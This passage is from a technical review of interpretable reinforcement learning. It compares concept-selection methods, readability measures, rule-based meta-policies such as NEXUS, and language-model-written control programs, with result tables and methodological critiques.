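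DRS also needs people or a language model to supply a list of candidate concepts. It then needs an ordinary trained policy to identify the best actions and a second network to estimate the Q-values. If those estimates are off by up to δ, the abstraction error of the selection can rise by up to 4δ. The policy doesn't have to be very good, at least in a simple game. In the grid game MiniGrid, DRS did equally well with a policy trained for only 100,000 steps.

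### Results in five environments

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler methods. One picked concepts at random, another those that were true about half the time, and the third those that individually best predicted Q-values. All the methods could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts.

The tests used cart-pole, MiniGrid with a key and a door, Pong, Boxing, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin doses. The table shows how much more reward the DRS agents earned than agents using the best simpler method. The last column covers weaker agents after a program corrected a random half of their concept values.

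| Environment | Exact concept values | Values predicted from images | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 159% more | at least 58% more | 40% more |
| MiniGrid | 28% more | "optimal" | 87% more |
| Pong | did poorly | "optimal" | 4% more |
| Boxing | 5% more | "optimal" | 0.5% more |
| Insulin dosing | 44% more | not tested | not tested |

These percentages can make the results look better than they are. If the best simpler method scored 20 out of 100, an agent that earned 159% more would still score only 52. The simpler methods also chose from the same list of concepts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance the agents lost by using named concepts.

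Oddly, DRS did badly in Pong when the concept values were exact and well when a network predicted them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty. Leakage might also explain the result, because the policy received the concept network's raw outputs, which the researchers left unrounded to preserve information. A unit for "the ball is above the middle" could then also encode how far above it was. Rounding the outputs and retraining the policy would test this.

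In MiniGrid, DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which two of the simpler methods never selected. This selection also makes sense to a person, because an agent that can turn and walk forward needs to know its direction.

### The number and accuracy of concepts

In MiniGrid, having more concepts raised the highest reward agents could reach, while more accurate concepts mainly helped them learn faster. In cart-pole, agents needed both more concepts and more accurate ones to score well. They scored at most 38 out of 100 with only two concepts, and at most 43 when their concepts were 85% accurate. With three concepts at 95% accuracy, they scored 77. That is high given that three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight situations, but it is still almost a quarter below the maximum.

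An accuracy of 95% was enough to score 93 in MiniGrid, but not to play Pong or dose insulin well. If errors were independent, all 11 of MiniGrid's concepts would be right 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). A quarter of Pong's 228 candidates is 57 concepts, which would all be right only 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁷). A longer list can distinguish more situations, but it also contains more mistakes.

A second version of the method, DRS-log, accounts for these errors. If a concept is right with probability p, two situations that differ in it still look different with probability p² + (1 − p)², because two errors cancel out. At 85% accuracy, this is 75%. A second concept that separates the same pair raises the probability to about 94%, so it can be worth selecting two concepts that would be redundant if both were always right.

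The last column of the table compares DRS with other selections after the concepts in all of them had been corrected. The gains from correction itself were smaller. In cart-pole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. DRS-log sometimes did worse after corrections, because it had selected concepts to suit the original error rates.

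DRS has been compared with human-chosen concepts only on bird photographs. Researchers usually work with 112 of the 312 available attributes, and DRS selected the same 112. The simple method that prefers attributes that are true about half the time also selected them, so the match is weak evidence for DRS in particular. No one has tested whether DRS can match a person's choice of concepts for an agent.

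### Scores that measure different costs

The experiments on named units measure different things, so averaging their results into one figure for lost performance would be meaningless. Only comparisons within the same experiment are informative. LICORICE's scores are percentages of the reward an agent gets when it is given the true concept values, so they reflect labelling errors but not the effect of anything missing from the concept list. SCoBots read object positions from the game's memory, so their scores don't reflect any performance lost in finding objects in images. Baugh and colleagues found a small loss when they turned a Blackjack network into rules, but that figure covers only that step. Tjoa and Guan didn't compare their lavaland robot or their half-cheetah with a standard agent.

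### Measuring readability without readers

A lower score may be worth accepting if the policy is much easier to read, but judging that requires a way to measure readability. Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two substitutes that a computer can measure. The time a policy takes to choose an action stands in for the work of following one decision by hand, and its size in bytes stands in for the work of reading all of it.

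A policy can contain many more parts than it uses for any one decision. A decision tree with four levels of questions contains 15 questions, but reaching a decision takes only four. A linear policy for LunarLander, which has eight inputs and four actions, has 32 weights and uses all of them for each decision.

To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues first rewrote each one as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another. A policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three formulas, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575, followed by comparisons to find the largest result. Without this rewriting, large and small policies of the same type got nearly the same readability scores.

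Researchers distilled standard agents into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. Trees were the quickest to follow for a single decision, but a small network could take less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between reward and readability was a network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and the half-cheetah task, which has 17, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

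Formal checks were also faster on small policies. For example, a program can search for a state near the ground in which the lander would fire its engine downwards, or prove that none exists. Kohler and colleagues ran such checks on linear policies and networks, and the proofs took longer for less readable policies.

These measures count operations but don't account for what the names mean. Renaming "ball height" to "x17" throughout a program would make it much harder to understand but no slower to run. A tree that follows the opponent's paddle in Pong could score as well on these measures as one that follows the ball. The measures also leave out the work of turning an image into named inputs. Kohler and colleagues showed that the measures agree with earlier user studies, mostly of classifiers, but had no participants of their own.

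### An agent that is readable only at the top

One way to keep a policy short in a game like Seaquest is to make only part of it readable. NEXUS, the system in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), uses a few rules to choose a skill and a separate neural network for each skill to choose the movements. In Seaquest, the rules make the submarine surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if neither applies.

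In a second version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a neural network picks one of them. When an enemy is near and a diver is available, a reader can see that both fighting and rescuing are allowed, but not why the network picks one over the other.

NEXUS has four rules with four conditions in total, and a decision takes three checks on average if every path through the rules is equally likely. NUDGE, an earlier agent whose rules choose each movement directly, has 16 rules with 46 conditions and needs 23.6 checks. The comparison favours NEXUS because its figures exclude the neural networks that steer and shoot. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to explain only why the agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewards.

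The table shows average scores over six runs. PPO and PQN are ordinary neural agents that received the same lists of objects, and BlendRL combines rules for movements with a neural policy.

| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Seaquest without enemies: score | Kangaroo: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 550 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 950 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 |
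| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 1,030 |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 |

Readable top-level rules didn't reduce the score in Seaquest, and they helped a lot when the enemies were removed, because the agent stopped trying to fight. The skills' own rewards alone don't explain the advantage, since PQN did much worse than NEXUS even when it trained on them. BlendRL did better than NEXUS in most comparisons, although its result without enemies varied enormously between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL's strength to extensive hand-written logic and see a trade-off between readable goals, human work and performance.

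They also list SCoBots' published scores, which aren't directly comparable because SCoBots trained for 20 million frames on the original games, while the other agents trained for 200 million on a new implementation.

### The human work that nobody timed

None of these papers reports how long the design took, so we can't judge whether Tjoa and Guan's trade of design time for training time is worthwhile. Raman and colleagues call choosing concepts by hand "time-consuming and costly" but don't measure it. Emunds and colleagues list their manual changes in detail but not how long the changes took. The closest thing to a measurement is the 45-minute length of Silva and Gombolay's sessions, in which volunteers worked with ready-made building blocks.

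Labelling time is easier to estimate. At five seconds per answer, a person would take five hours to give the 3,600 answers needed to label LICORICE's 300 states in DoorKey. DRS still requires labelling, because it needs the value of every candidate concept in its sample of states before it can discard any. DRS itself runs in under ten minutes. The concept networks in those experiments learned from 50,000 steps of play, with true values that the simulator could supply without human labelling.

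People have to define the concepts as well as choose them. For the insulin task, they set the thresholds that turn measurements such as glucose level into yes-or-no concepts. Mao and colleagues point out that SCoBots and LICORICE both need concepts defined in advance, and that these may differ from one environment to the next. In hand-set networks, people must also choose every weight, and all the methods need tests of whether the labels are true.

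Ordinary agents also take human work, since someone has to write their rewards, tune their training and investigate their failures. A useful study would have one team build an ordinary agent and another build a readable one for the same task, and record the hours each team spent until its agent passed the same tests. The study should also include a later change to the task, because that is when readable parts ought to save time.

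### Language models as designers

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a policy. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes MLES, a system that uses Python programs instead of a neural policy. MLES prompts a language model to write a program, runs it, and gives the model the score and images of what happened. The model then revises the program or combines ideas from several. The system keeps the 16 best programs and stops after 2,000 requests to the model.

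The table shows average scores over five runs with GPT-4o-mini. In LunarLander, a score above 1 means the craft landed in every case. In Car Racing, a score of 100 means the car completed every track.

| Method | LunarLander: training | LunarLander: new cases | Car Racing: training | Car Racing: new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Language model without images | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
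| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

A readable program therefore did about as well as a standard neural agent with the same number of attempts at each task. The images made a large difference in Car Racing. These runs started from a simple working program. Without that program, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 in LunarLander training. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01 from scratch, and a perfect 100 in Car Racing, so better models reduce the need for a person to provide a starting program.

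*GRAIL*, by contrast, keeps a trainable policy, and training adapts the language model's definitions of concepts such as "left of" to each game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Skiing, the reference point for "left of" is halfway between two flags.

Reward alone wouldn't keep these meanings in place. As *GRAIL* explains, nothing in ordinary training stops "left" and "right" from swapping, since the agent can play equally well with the names reversed. The method therefore compares each trained function with the language model's version at a grid of positions and adds a penalty for differences:

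loss = reinforcement learning loss + c × (1 − f × t/T) × difference

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If f is 1, the penalty has half its strength midway through training and none at the end. The weakening penalty lets the agent learn what "left" should mean in a particular game, but the final definition may no longer be what a reader expects. In Skiing, the trained concepts are active in a diagonal region above each flag, which reflects when the skier should start to steer, so "time to turn" might be a better name than "left of the flags".

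### Who checks what the language model wrote?

A person can check GRAIL's concepts fairly easily because each function takes only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects. Its output can be plotted for every combination of the two, and such a plot revealed the diagonal region. A concept that depended on 20 inputs couldn't be plotted this way.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review MLES's programs. The students reported that they could understand the code and found its comments particularly helpful. But the language model wrote the comments as well as the code, and a wrong comment can be as easy to follow as a correct one. Hu and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict an action or find a planted error. Towers and colleagues' study showed that such self-reports are weak evidence of understanding.

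NEXUS gives the best record of what checking involves. Emunds and colleagues had GPT-4o propose skills, rewards and rules from the game manuals, then corrected the results themselves. They kept most of the structure, but for Seaquest they removed one of the four skills, rewrote the rewards for the other three, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and changed the order of the rules. For Crafter, a survival game, they wrote the rewards by hand.

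Some of these changes only made the code run in their system, but others changed what a named function calculated. GPT-4o's code calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number of divers with valid positions. If those positions belong to divers still in the water, the function would return six whenever no divers were in view, and the rules would treat the submarine as full and send the agent to the surface. Emunds and colleagues replaced this calculation with the game's own counter. The original function was one line long and had a clear name, `num_divers_collected`, but to catch the error, a reader would have had to know what the list of positions contained or try the function on a screen with no divers in sight.
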